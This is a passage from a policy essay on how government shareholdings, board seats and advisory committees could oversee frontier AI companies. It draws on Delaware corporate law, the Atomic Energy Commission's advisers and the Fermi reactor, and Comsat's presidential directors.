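# Public ownership and advisory bodies as tools for overseeing AI

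## What owners and advisers can see and stop

Public ownership and advisory bodies are two ways a government can try to influence artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Under public ownership, the state holds some or all of a company's shares. An advisory body is a standing group of outside experts or representatives who advise a decision-maker but cannot issue orders. Governments have used both for decades, in fields including nuclear power and vaccines. In 2026, both became real possibilities for frontier AI companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

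That June, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported, President Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all favoured giving the American public shares in AI companies. But they wanted different things. Trump talked about the public benefiting from AI's success. Sanders wanted the public to own half of each company because, his staff said, a 50% stake would give it decision-making power. Altman told Sanders that he could not support that figure. The European Union and the United Nations also appointed expert panels on AI that month.

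The disagreement is about oversight, which means the ability of someone outside a company's management to learn what the company is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. Sharing the profits does not provide oversight, because a citizen who gets a yearly cheque from an AI company knows no more about its next model than anyone else.

Four questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a reactor agency and a UN panel. The first is what the owner or adviser could see, since raw test results reveal very different things from published accounts. The second is what it could stop, if anything, such as a product launch, a training run or a merger. The third is whom it answered to, because an inspector whose boss wants the company to grow has a conflict of interest, however good the inspector's access. The fourth is whether the arrangement survived the next change of government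 or the next budget.

### What a share gives its holder

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. American company law is mostly state law, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a library of law-school texts. Shareholders elect the directors, can usually remove them by majority vote, and must consent to some major transactions, such as most mergers. The board hires and fires the executives and oversees the company's long-term plans. Shareholders do not normally vote on business decisions such as whether to train a larger model, how long to test it and when to release it.

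Shareholders have only a "qualified right" to inspect a company's books and records, as the law firm Cooley (2025) describes it. Court rulings had been widening what they could demand until March 2025, when Delaware narrowed the right by amending section 220, the part of its company law that covers inspection. An ordinary request now reaches only a list of formal documents. The list begins with the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter (Wyrick Robbins, *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*), and also covers board minutes and the papers that directors received for their decisions. Anyone who wants more has to meet a higher standard. The company may also put reasonable limits on how a shareholder uses or passes on the records, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025); Zeberkiewicz helped to draft the amendments. If a worrying AI test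 result never went to the board, an ordinary request will probably not turn it up.

Directors can see far more. Section 220 gives them access to the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and they attend board meetings and can question executives. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to this law, tells directors to review critically what management gives them and not to "accept it blindly". But the law does not require them to read everything, and section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff. A director can therefore meet the legal standard and still know mostly what management chose to report.

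Fiduciary duty further complicates the role of a government director, meaning a board member chosen by the state. Every director has this legal duty to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders. Delaware law divides it into care and loyalty. Care means making informed decisions, and courts step in only for gross negligence. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and directors appointed by a president or a minister are not exempt.

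Such a director might want to hold back a profitable model because it could help strangers carry out cyberattacks. The director can argue that releasing it would hurt the company through lawsuits and lost trust. If the board agrees, the courts will rarely overturn its decision, because Delaware law presumes that directors without a conflict of interest who act carefully and in good faith made a legitimate business decision. The director's case is weaker if it rests on protecting the public at shareholders' expense. It becomes much stronger if a statute forbids the release, since directors may not break the law for profit and must make a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with regulation. A government director is therefore more useful where good rules already exist.

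OpenAI and Anthropic are a partial exception. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This gives a director who is concerned about safety more grounds to argue for it, though the rest of the board does not have to agree.

Most of these rules are defaults, and a government with bargaining power could negotiate different ones. A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, and can give those directors more votes than other directors. Only the holders of that class can vote to remove such a director without cause, which would protect the state's representative from removal by the other shareholders unless they had cause. Another provision of the Delaware Code lets a company make contracts with current or prospective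 shareholders despite the board's general authority. Such a contract can require a shareholder's consent before the company takes particular steps.

### From a passive stake to full ownership

Public ownership therefore covers several quite different amounts of control.

| Form of ownership | What the state can see | What the state can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake: shares that bring a financial return but no board seat, and no free vote or a restricted one | What any shareholder can demand | Nothing |
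| Golden share: a special share, often worth little money, with a veto over listed decisions | What the company must submit for consent | The listed decisions |
| Government director | Board papers and company records | Little alone, unless the charter grants extra votes |
| Majority stake | Whatever the directors it elects can see | Most things, by replacing the board |
| Full state ownership | Whatever its officials have the skill to find and understand | Anything, within the law |

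Control increases from the top of the table to the bottom, but the ability to see what a company is doing does not increase in step with the ability to stop it. The holder of a golden share may be able to block a sale to a foreign buyer without knowing what the company is training. For AI oversight, the veto would have to cover training runs or releases, and the company would have to report them early enough for the holder to block them. A government director on a board of nine may hear about a dangerous model months before the public does, but then lose the vote eight to one. An obvious remedy is for the government to hold both a golden share and a board seat, so that the director works alongside someone who can act on what the director learns.

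The 50% stake in Sanders's plan is just short of a majority, but few outside investors could outvote a single holder of that size, and NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* described the plan as effectively putting the companies under federal control. Even a majority owner has to work through a board, and the other shareholders keep some protection. For example, if the government used its control to buy the company's services cheaply, those shareholders could challenge the deal in court unless disinterested directors or shareholders had approved it or the terms were fair.

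Full ownership removes those other shareholders. A state can become the sole owner by founding a company or by nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership. Even then, the managers know more about the work than the officials above them.

### Advisers and what follows from their advice

An advisory body has no votes and no veto, so its influence depends on what must happen after it gives its advice. In the weakest arrangement, a minister can appoint and dismiss members at will, and the department chooses what to show them. A committee created by statute is harder to abolish, because the executive cannot do it alone. Its independence is less protected, since somebody still picks the members and pays the staff.

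Advisers have more leverage when they have a right to a public reply. The decision-maker can still reject the advice but must publicly give reasons, which others can challenge. Advisers who can trigger an inquiry have more leverage still. The EU's scientific panel on AI cannot order a company to do anything, but it can issue a qualified alert to the European Commission, which can. This formal warning lets the Commission use its powers of inquiry.

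OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows what a strong adviser might look like and where it might fail. It proposes that Congress make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, permanent by statute. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model, and developers would publish CAISI's findings along with their response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

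Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, pointed out that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up. If CAISI were underfunded, it would miss its deadlines and companies would release their models anyway. Khan also noted that there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers on OpenAI's list, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. CAISI would have to develop the methods with the companies whose models it was testing. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests, which would make the evaluator more than an adviser.

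Formal status does not determine whom a body answers to, either, and reporting lines can shift without any change in statute. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office by November 2026.

### What regulation offers without ownership

A government can inspect a company without owning shares in it, so anyone arguing for public ownership has to show what it would add to ordinary regulation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission powers that no passive shareholder can match. The Commission can demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

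The American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. Khan noticed a gap in this sort of transparency when OpenAI proposed it nationally: the company writes the framework and the report and decides what to redact, while the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework.

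Federal arrangements have looser formal terms. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up early government access to powerful models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that companies could decline and that officials gained no authority to block a launch. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord behind that deadline is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

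Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government can already stop releases, but the next president could give up that power without asking Congress.

Existing law may also let the federal government learn more about AI companies than it does now. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the president could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which permits surveys of the country's industrial base, to question AI companies every quarter about their best models. The survey would include models that a company uses only internally, which are the hardest for outsiders to learn about.

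Three substantial bills were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government some power to block dangerous models, and preserve stronger state laws. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

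The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also allow limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill, evaluators would see test results that a government director would learn of only if management brought them to the board. It is hard to find a form of ownership short of a majority stake that would give the state as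 much.

### When the owner is also the regulator

Ownership can also make regulation worse by creating an owner-regulator conflict, in which the same government profits from a company and polices it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. If a safety order then cut the share price by a tenth, the government that issued it would lose $6 billion on paper. Critics cited in The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* warned that ownership would undermine AI regulation for this sort of reason. A shareholding creates a sharper conflict than taxation does. Governments already profit from successful companies through taxes and still manage to regulate them, but tax revenue comes from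 the whole economy, whereas a shareholding ties the treasury to a handful of firms and makes its losses from each decision against them visible. Spreading the stake across all the leading companies would reduce the temptation to favour one over its rivals, but not the temptation to go easy on them all. Giving the shares to one agency and regulatory power to another should help more, provided that the official above both agencies does not care chiefly about the share price.

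## Atomic energy in the United States: one agency as owner, promoter and regulator

The United States has already faced the conflict between owning an industry and regulating it, in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress gave control of the field to a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC owned the fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it, and it built the country's nuclear weapons. From 1954 it also had to help private companies build reactors and make sure those reactors were safe. Committees of outside experts advised it throughout.

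### What the 1946 Act made public property

The government already owned most of the atomic industry, because the Army had built it during the war to make the first bombs. Congress had to decide who would run it. The first bill implied military control, and many atomic scientists objected, according to *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker. President Harry Truman signed a compromise on 1 August 1946 that put civilians in charge and gave the armed forces a liaison committee.

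The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* centred on fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took ownership of all such material in the country, whoever had made it, and compensated any previous owners. Nobody else could own a plant that produced it, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC could distribute material for research or medicine, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Private owners could keep uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it after mining.

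The Act also controlled knowledge. Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, again with compensation, and inventors had to report new ones to the AEC. A new class of secrets, "restricted data", covered almost all information about making bombs, producing fissionable material and using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

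Companies and universities did much of the work, in plants and laboratories that the government owned. For example, a group of private universities ran Brookhaven National Laboratory under contract. Congress required contractors who produced fissionable material to report to the AEC, submit to frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. Because its inspectors could go into the plants, the AEC had better access than a company director gets, but the people who knew each plant best still worked for the contractor.

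Five commissioners led the AEC, and the president appointed them with the Senate's consent. He could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he decided each year how much fissionable material the agency would produce. The AEC also had to keep a joint committee of the House and Senate "fully and currently informed".

### Private reactors under a public promoter

Gross (1976) explained in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that by 1954 Congress wanted nuclear electricity at competitive prices and expected private companies to help deliver it. A new Atomic Energy Act let the AEC license utilities to own reactors and hold nuclear material. A utility needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. The AEC still made weapons and ran its own research, and it now also had to encourage and regulate a private industry. In 1956 the legal scholar John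 Palfrey, whom Gross quotes, predicted that conflicting considerations would put constant pressure on the commissioners.

Even then, the government kept title to the nuclear material in private reactors. Congress gave up that title in 1964, according to notes to the federal code on CustomsMobile. The same law stated that private ownership did not diminish the AEC's existing authority to regulate the material. At least in law, this counts against the argument that the state must own a dangerous technology to control it.

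### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, whom the president appointed for six-year terms. They chose their own chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb.

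Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October; the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. They did not lack information, since they heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the AEC's intelligence staff, and consulted the commissioners.

No member of the General Advisory Committee supported the crash programme. Their report began with the technical difficulties. A fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, which reactors would have to make. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and developing one that did might take many. The members were also unsure whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Yet they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

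Their larger objection was to the destruction such a bomb would cause. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no limit except what a plane or ship could carry. The committee expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with a damage area of hundreds of square miles. Nobody could use it only against military targets. The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and the same report urged the AEC to intensify its work on tactical atomic weapons and study ways of producing more fissionable material.

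The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never produce one. They argued that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage, and that restraint would set an example. If the Soviet Union used a Super anyway, they argued, America's atomic bombs would allow a comparable reprisal.

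Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They used stronger moral language than the majority, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their commitment was more conditional. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspections. Both annexes relied on the claim that the existing stockpile made restraint safe, which a president worried about Soviet progress would have had to accept before following their advice.

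The commissioners passed the decision to President Truman. In their memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they described the problem as one that the AEC could not finally resolve. The advisers met again in early December, and none had changed position. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952, well within the committee's five-year estimate.

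The physicist Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advisers had been basically correct, but they had no way to slow Truman down. The 1946 Act let the military liaison committee take an objection to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could bring it to the president, but it gave the scientists no such route. They could not take their case to the public either, because most of the report stayed secret until 1974. Dissent could also be used against an adviser. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after proceedings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges.

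### The Fermi reactor and the withheld letter

A separate group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, was formed in 1953. The AEC relied on it heavily at first, having only recently set up its own staff to evaluate reactor hazards. In 1956 the committee considered an application from the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium headed by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison. Cisler wanted to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo, and name it after Fermi.

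The design was a fast breeder, which produces plutonium fuel while it consumes uranium. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The nearest precedent was a small experimental breeder that Argonne National Laboratory operated for the AEC in Idaho. Under some conditions, that reactor's chain reaction had sped up as the core grew hotter, whereas a safe reactor's should slow down. In November 1955, part of its core melted during an experiment.

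On 6 June 1956 the committee told the AEC that it knew of no facts showing the reactor to be unsafe at the site, but that it lacked the information to assure the AEC that the reactor would be safe. It doubted that the experiments planned at the time would provide that information before the company wanted to start the reactor. It recommended far more research and faster work on a larger experimental breeder. Members disagreed about how likely the research was to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that it would and said that some colleagues were as low as 50%.

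Brooks thought that the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the project's national importance justified. That division of labour makes sense if the commissioners have no stake in the answer, but Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, did. He was defending a policy of leaving power reactors to private industry against Democrats who wanted the government to build its own. On 28 June, before the AEC had decided whether to grant the permit, he told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there.

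The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the safeguards committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee while asking for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy, demanded the whole letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and Anderson's staff sent it back. Michigan's governor asked for a copy too, and the AEC refused.

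Officials had serious reasons for keeping the letter secret. They said that advisers would be less useful if outsiders could read their advice before the commissioners had acted on it, and that this letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the discussions around it. But Harold Price, who was in charge of reactor licensing, had given the applicant a copy in mid-June, so the company had the warning but the state where it planned to build did not. When the commissioners learned of this in the autumn, they released the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

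By then the commissioners had voted, on 1 August, three to one to give the company a conditional permit, with Murray against. The company would have to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Price's staff had agreed with the safeguards committee about the unsolved problems but were more hopeful of solving them, and the company had added many of the recommended tests to its plans. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction before it was satisfied about safety, but he did not want to delay an important programme.

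Rogers McCullough, the safeguards committee's chairman, told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, so it would be too simple to say that the promoters overruled the safety experts. But the arrangement let the company spend heavily on a plant before anyone had answered the hardest question about it, which would make a later refusal more difficult.

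Anderson ordered a study of AEC licensing and introduced a bill in March 1957. The AEC opposed compulsory hearings and the routine publication of safety reports. Congress still passed a law that year that made the safeguards committee a statutory body, required it to review every power reactor application, and made its reports public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, has the committee's letters since then on its website, beginning with those listed in *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports*.

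The Fermi reactor eventually began operating, and on 5 October 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the incident in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). Ten years before the accident, Brooks had warned that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them in apparently trivial details, and had wanted a prototype to find them. The accident harmed nobody outside the plant, so it does not show that the AEC's staff had been wrong to trust the reactor's containment.

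### Why Congress split the agency

Anderson had also raised the idea of moving regulation to a separate agency. In 1956 Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, argued against it. They thought a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose its daily contact with the laboratories. Price's staff had no research capability of their own and got most of their information from the applicant, the safeguards committee and the AEC's reactor developers. This dependence made separation difficult, but it also meant the regulators often judged a reactor using evidence from people who wanted to build it. Anderson's own investigator, David Toll, thought the case for a single agency would weaken once commercial nuclear power arrived.

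By the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) safety research was in trouble. If a large pipe broke in an ordinary water-cooled reactor, emergency systems had to get water into the core before the fuel melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. The AEC held hearings on its cooling standards for about two years and announced new requirements in December 1973. In September 1974, a leading engineer at the Idaho laboratory resigned in protest. The New York Times gave front-page coverage to the resignation letter, which made serious allegations against the AEC.

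Critics of licensing pointed out that the AEC rarely denied a permit. According to Gross, its staff spent about a year working through an application with the utility and had usually decided in favour of the application, at least informally, before the public hearing. By then the utility had spent large sums on land, equipment and design. Local opponents could call evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but they had little money and less expertise. The licensing staff worked in a separate part of the agency from the staff who promoted atomic energy, but both answered to the same five commissioners.

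The industry complained that these opponents caused delays, but in a Federal Power Commission survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973, legal challenges accounted for only nine months of delay across all the plants, compared with 84 months for poor labour productivity and 68 for late equipment. Opponents had also exposed real problems, including weaknesses in the standards for reactor cooling.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) acknowledged growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the nuclear industry and promoting its technology. But the committee also wanted to bring scattered energy research together so that the country could become self-sufficient in energy, possibly by 1984. President Nixon had pressed for the reorganisation during the energy shortage of 1973. Congress had known about the AEC's conflict of interest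 since at least 1956, so the shortage probably explains the timing better than any new discovery about safety.

President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC and a new energy research agency began work the following January, and the research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress had separated the regulator from the promoter, but much of the technical knowledge stayed with the promoter because the national laboratories went to the research agency.

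### The safeguards committee after 2025

The separation lasted about 50 years. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reported that President Trump had undone much of it without abolishing the NRC. In February 2025, Trump ordered the agency to submit its significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. He fired an NRC commissioner that June, and Energy Department officials joined a board overseeing reform of the agency. Three NRC and Energy Department officials told Camacho that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the department, and sometimes at their direction.

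The administration says that overregulation has stifled nuclear power for decades. Safety advocates cited by Camacho blame cheap natural gas, a lack of financing and other factors outside the NRC's control. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the overhaul an experiment that would show whether regulation had been the obstacle. Presidential control has not always sped things up. A rule to regulate fusion differently from fission was ready for publication in May 2025 but was still under White House review in February 2026. That month the NRC also announced a reorganisation to speed up licensing (Nuclear News, *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing*, 2026).

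Trump's main order on the NRC, signed on 23 May 2025, required the safeguards committee's functions to be cut to the minimum necessary for its statutory duties, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The committee's licensing reviews must concentrate on issues that are novel and noteworthy. It kept meeting in 2026, and in June it took up construction plans for the Clinch River nuclear project, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Schedules June Review Meeting*. The notice for its July meeting, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, said the committee would take on other work only if the NRC's commissioners told it to.

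There is a reasonable case for not having experts review the routine parts of a familiar design, and the Fermi reactor would have counted as novel under almost any test. But the committee has lost some of its freedom to decide what deserves attention, and the loose zirconium at Fermi might not have looked noteworthy in advance.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The AEC is an imperfect model for a government that wants to take charge of frontier AI, because it depended on control of a scarce physical material. Enriched uranium and plutonium came from enormous plants, which the government already owned in 1946, and inspectors could weigh the plants' output. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Once a company has published a model, the government cannot recall the copies as the AEC could recall uranium.

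Advanced computer chips are a closer match for fissionable material. Few factories can make them, and the largest AI models need great numbers of them in data centres that are hard to hide. A government could license and count these chips much as the AEC licensed uranium, but it would struggle to decide how many are too many. The AEC could refuse to hand over enough material for a bomb because physicists had a fair idea of how much that was. No fixed number of chips provides a similar limit, because better training methods get more out of the same hardware, and the chips also do a great deal of harmless work.

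In 1946 Congress was mostly transferring property from one part of the government to another, whereas private investors have paid for the leading AI models and data centres. The researchers who understand those models and data centres can also resign. Proposals to turn AI companies into national laboratories would have to deal with both facts.

Some of the AEC's methods did not depend on ownership and transfer more easily to AI. A government contract with an AI company could include reporting duties, frequent inspections and limits on subcontracting. These would let officials see a good deal of the company's work, but to judge it they would also need researchers and testing facilities independent of the company and of any agency trying to speed up that work. The AEC's regulators never had enough independent researchers or testing facilities.

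Lack of power to stop projects was less of a problem, since the AEC could refuse a licence or take back material, though it seldom refused a licence. Its advisers had no such power, but publication gave the safeguards committee some leverage because unions, state officials and members of Congress could use its warnings. Three unions did so in 1956, forcing a hearing on the Fermi permit. An AI panel with full access to secret test results but no right to publish its conclusions would be in much the same position as Oppenheimer's committee.

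The AEC answered to a president and a congressional committee who also wanted more nuclear power. The president and the committee learned of the Fermi warning largely because Murray disagreed with Strauss and Democrats and Republicans were fighting over who should build reactors. A government trying to win a race in AI would put similar pressure on its agency, and no one could count on a well-placed dissenter to make the risks public.

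The government's monopoly on owning nuclear material ended in 1964, and the AEC ended in 1975. The safeguards committee, which has never had the power to give orders, still exists. Congress wrote the committee and its main duties into law in 1957, so Trump could reduce its work but could not abolish it by executive order.

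## Satellites: Comsat's presidential directors and the Intelsat consortium

Sixteen years after Congress made fissionable material public property, it had to decide who should own communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television between continents, and this time it chose a private company. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) sold shares and aimed to make a profit, but the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the satellites. People now propose both arrangements for AI: government directors on a company's board, and a group of countries that owns the technology jointly.

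### Why Congress put public directors in a private company

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that it planned a global satellite system. AT&T already handled almost all international calls from the United States. Its satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so they would have needed costly ground stations. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, since most calls were between the United States and Europe. President Kennedy's administration wanted to reach poor countries, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence there.

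Officials disagreed about ownership, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The State Department favoured public ownership because it wanted to negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department favoured it because of concerns about monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected that to be quicker.

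Congress was divided too. Senator Robert Kerr wanted the carriers, the companies that transmit telephone and telegraph traffic, to own the system (Smith, 1968, *An Exploration of the Communications Satellite Corporation*). Opponents of the final bill filibustered it in the summer of 1962. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, called the law that passed a compromise in which Congress refused to give the system to the carriers alone but also rejected any form of government ownership.

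The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* reserved half of Comsat's shares for carriers and offered the rest to the public. The carriers and the public shareholders each elected six of the fifteen directors, and no carrier could vote for more than three. The president appointed the remaining three directors for three-year terms, with the Senate's consent. If the carriers' six directors had ever opposed the public shareholders' six, the president's three would have decided the vote.

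Leonard Marks, one of Comsat's first directors, told the COMSAT History Project that the government had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the technology and given it to the company for free, with a mandate to look after the public interest. The government took no shares in return, but it got three seats on the board and a good deal of regulatory power.

### What the presidential directors did

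In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984–85), Breslow, Comsat's corporate secretary, said the three presidential directors were there to keep the carriers from dominating a company that represented the United States abroad. But he said the Act "doesn't say anywhere what they're supposed to do".

President Johnson appointed famous people: Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors; George Meany, the country's leading trade unionist; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. Kerr attended one meeting and then resigned, because the university's governing board met on the same day. Later presidents were slow to fill vacancies. One seat became vacant in 1974, and the man nominated for it was still unconfirmed two years later. After Donner retired in January 1977, Meany was the only presidential director until March 1979, when President Carter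 appointed Joan Tobin, who had worked on his campaign. Breslow thought that political appointees had served the company as well as the famous directors had. That may be true, but serving Comsat was not the same as overseeing it for the public.

The directors could see a lot of what Comsat did. The company began with a board and almost no staff, and the board stayed closely involved in management for years. Until the late 1970s, managers needed board approval to spend more than $100,000, so the directors reviewed individual purchases of ground-station equipment.

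It is harder to find anything the presidential directors stopped. They held only three of the fifteen votes, so they could not block a decision without support from other directors, and the board seldom divided. Managers dealt with objections before meetings, and if a director was still unhappy, the board usually postponed the decision. Breslow could recall only one clear dissent on policy, when John Johnson, a Comsat executive on the board, opposed a joint venture with IBM. The venture went ahead. Working by consensus gives a lone director some influence, because colleagues will put off a vote to win that director over. It also hides how the director used that influence. Breslow's minutes recorded unanimous decisions, so a presidential director might have changed several of them without leaving any trace.

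The carriers did lose their hold on the board, but for other reasons. Their combined holding fell from 50% to about 38% by the end of 1968, after the telecommunications company ITT sold shares and its two representatives resigned (COMSAT, 1969). Comsat then persuaded Congress to link the number of carrier directors to the size of the carriers' holding. Around the end of 1972, the FCC told AT&T, the shareholder that the presidential directors were supposed to counterbalance, that it would have to sell its Comsat shares before it could expand in domestic satellite communications. AT&T sold them in June 1973.

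Most of the government's power over Comsat came from outside its board. The Act required the company to notify the State Department of any business negotiations with foreign bodies. The FCC set its accounting rules, approved the satellites' technical characteristics, and had to authorise borrowing and new share issues. If Comsat departed from the policy in the Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. It is difficult to say what the three presidential directors added beyond good connections. Still, the seats lasted through several changes of government. President George H. W. Bush was filling one as late as March 1990, according to *Nomination of James B. Edwards To Be a Member of the Board* (1990).

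### The Union Pacific precedent

Congress had tried government directors a century earlier, on the Union Pacific, which built much of the first railway across the American West with federal land and loans. Under an amending Act of 1864, the government appointed five directors who, unlike the other directors, did not have to own shares. They also had a regular reporting line, which Comsat's presidential directors lacked, and sent reports to the Secretary of the Interior from that year.

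The government directors of Union Pacific did not prevent a major fraud. Company insiders also controlled Crédit Mobilier, a construction company, and used it to overcharge the railway for building the line. A federal commission later estimated that officers and directors had made $23.3 million from the fraud, according to Trains, a railway magazine. A U.S. House committee investigated dealings in Crédit Mobilier shares between Oakes Ames, a congressman and leading figure in the scheme, and other members of Congress. So even a clear warning from the government directors might have reached politicians with a financial stake in the fraud.

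In 1873 Congress imposed more direct controls on Union Pacific, which inspectors and prosecutors could enforce without winning a vote on the board. The rules, which appear in the federal code under *Title LXIV.-Railways*, opened all of the railway's books to the Treasury Secretary at any time and barred directors and officers from having a private interest in its contracts. Anyone who paid a dividend from anything but net earnings could go to prison for up to two years.

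Congress also kept the government directors, and the companies they monitored had to pay them ten dollars a day plus travel. The directors were still reporting in December 1896, the date of the two-page *Report of Government directors, 1896*.

### Whom a government director serves

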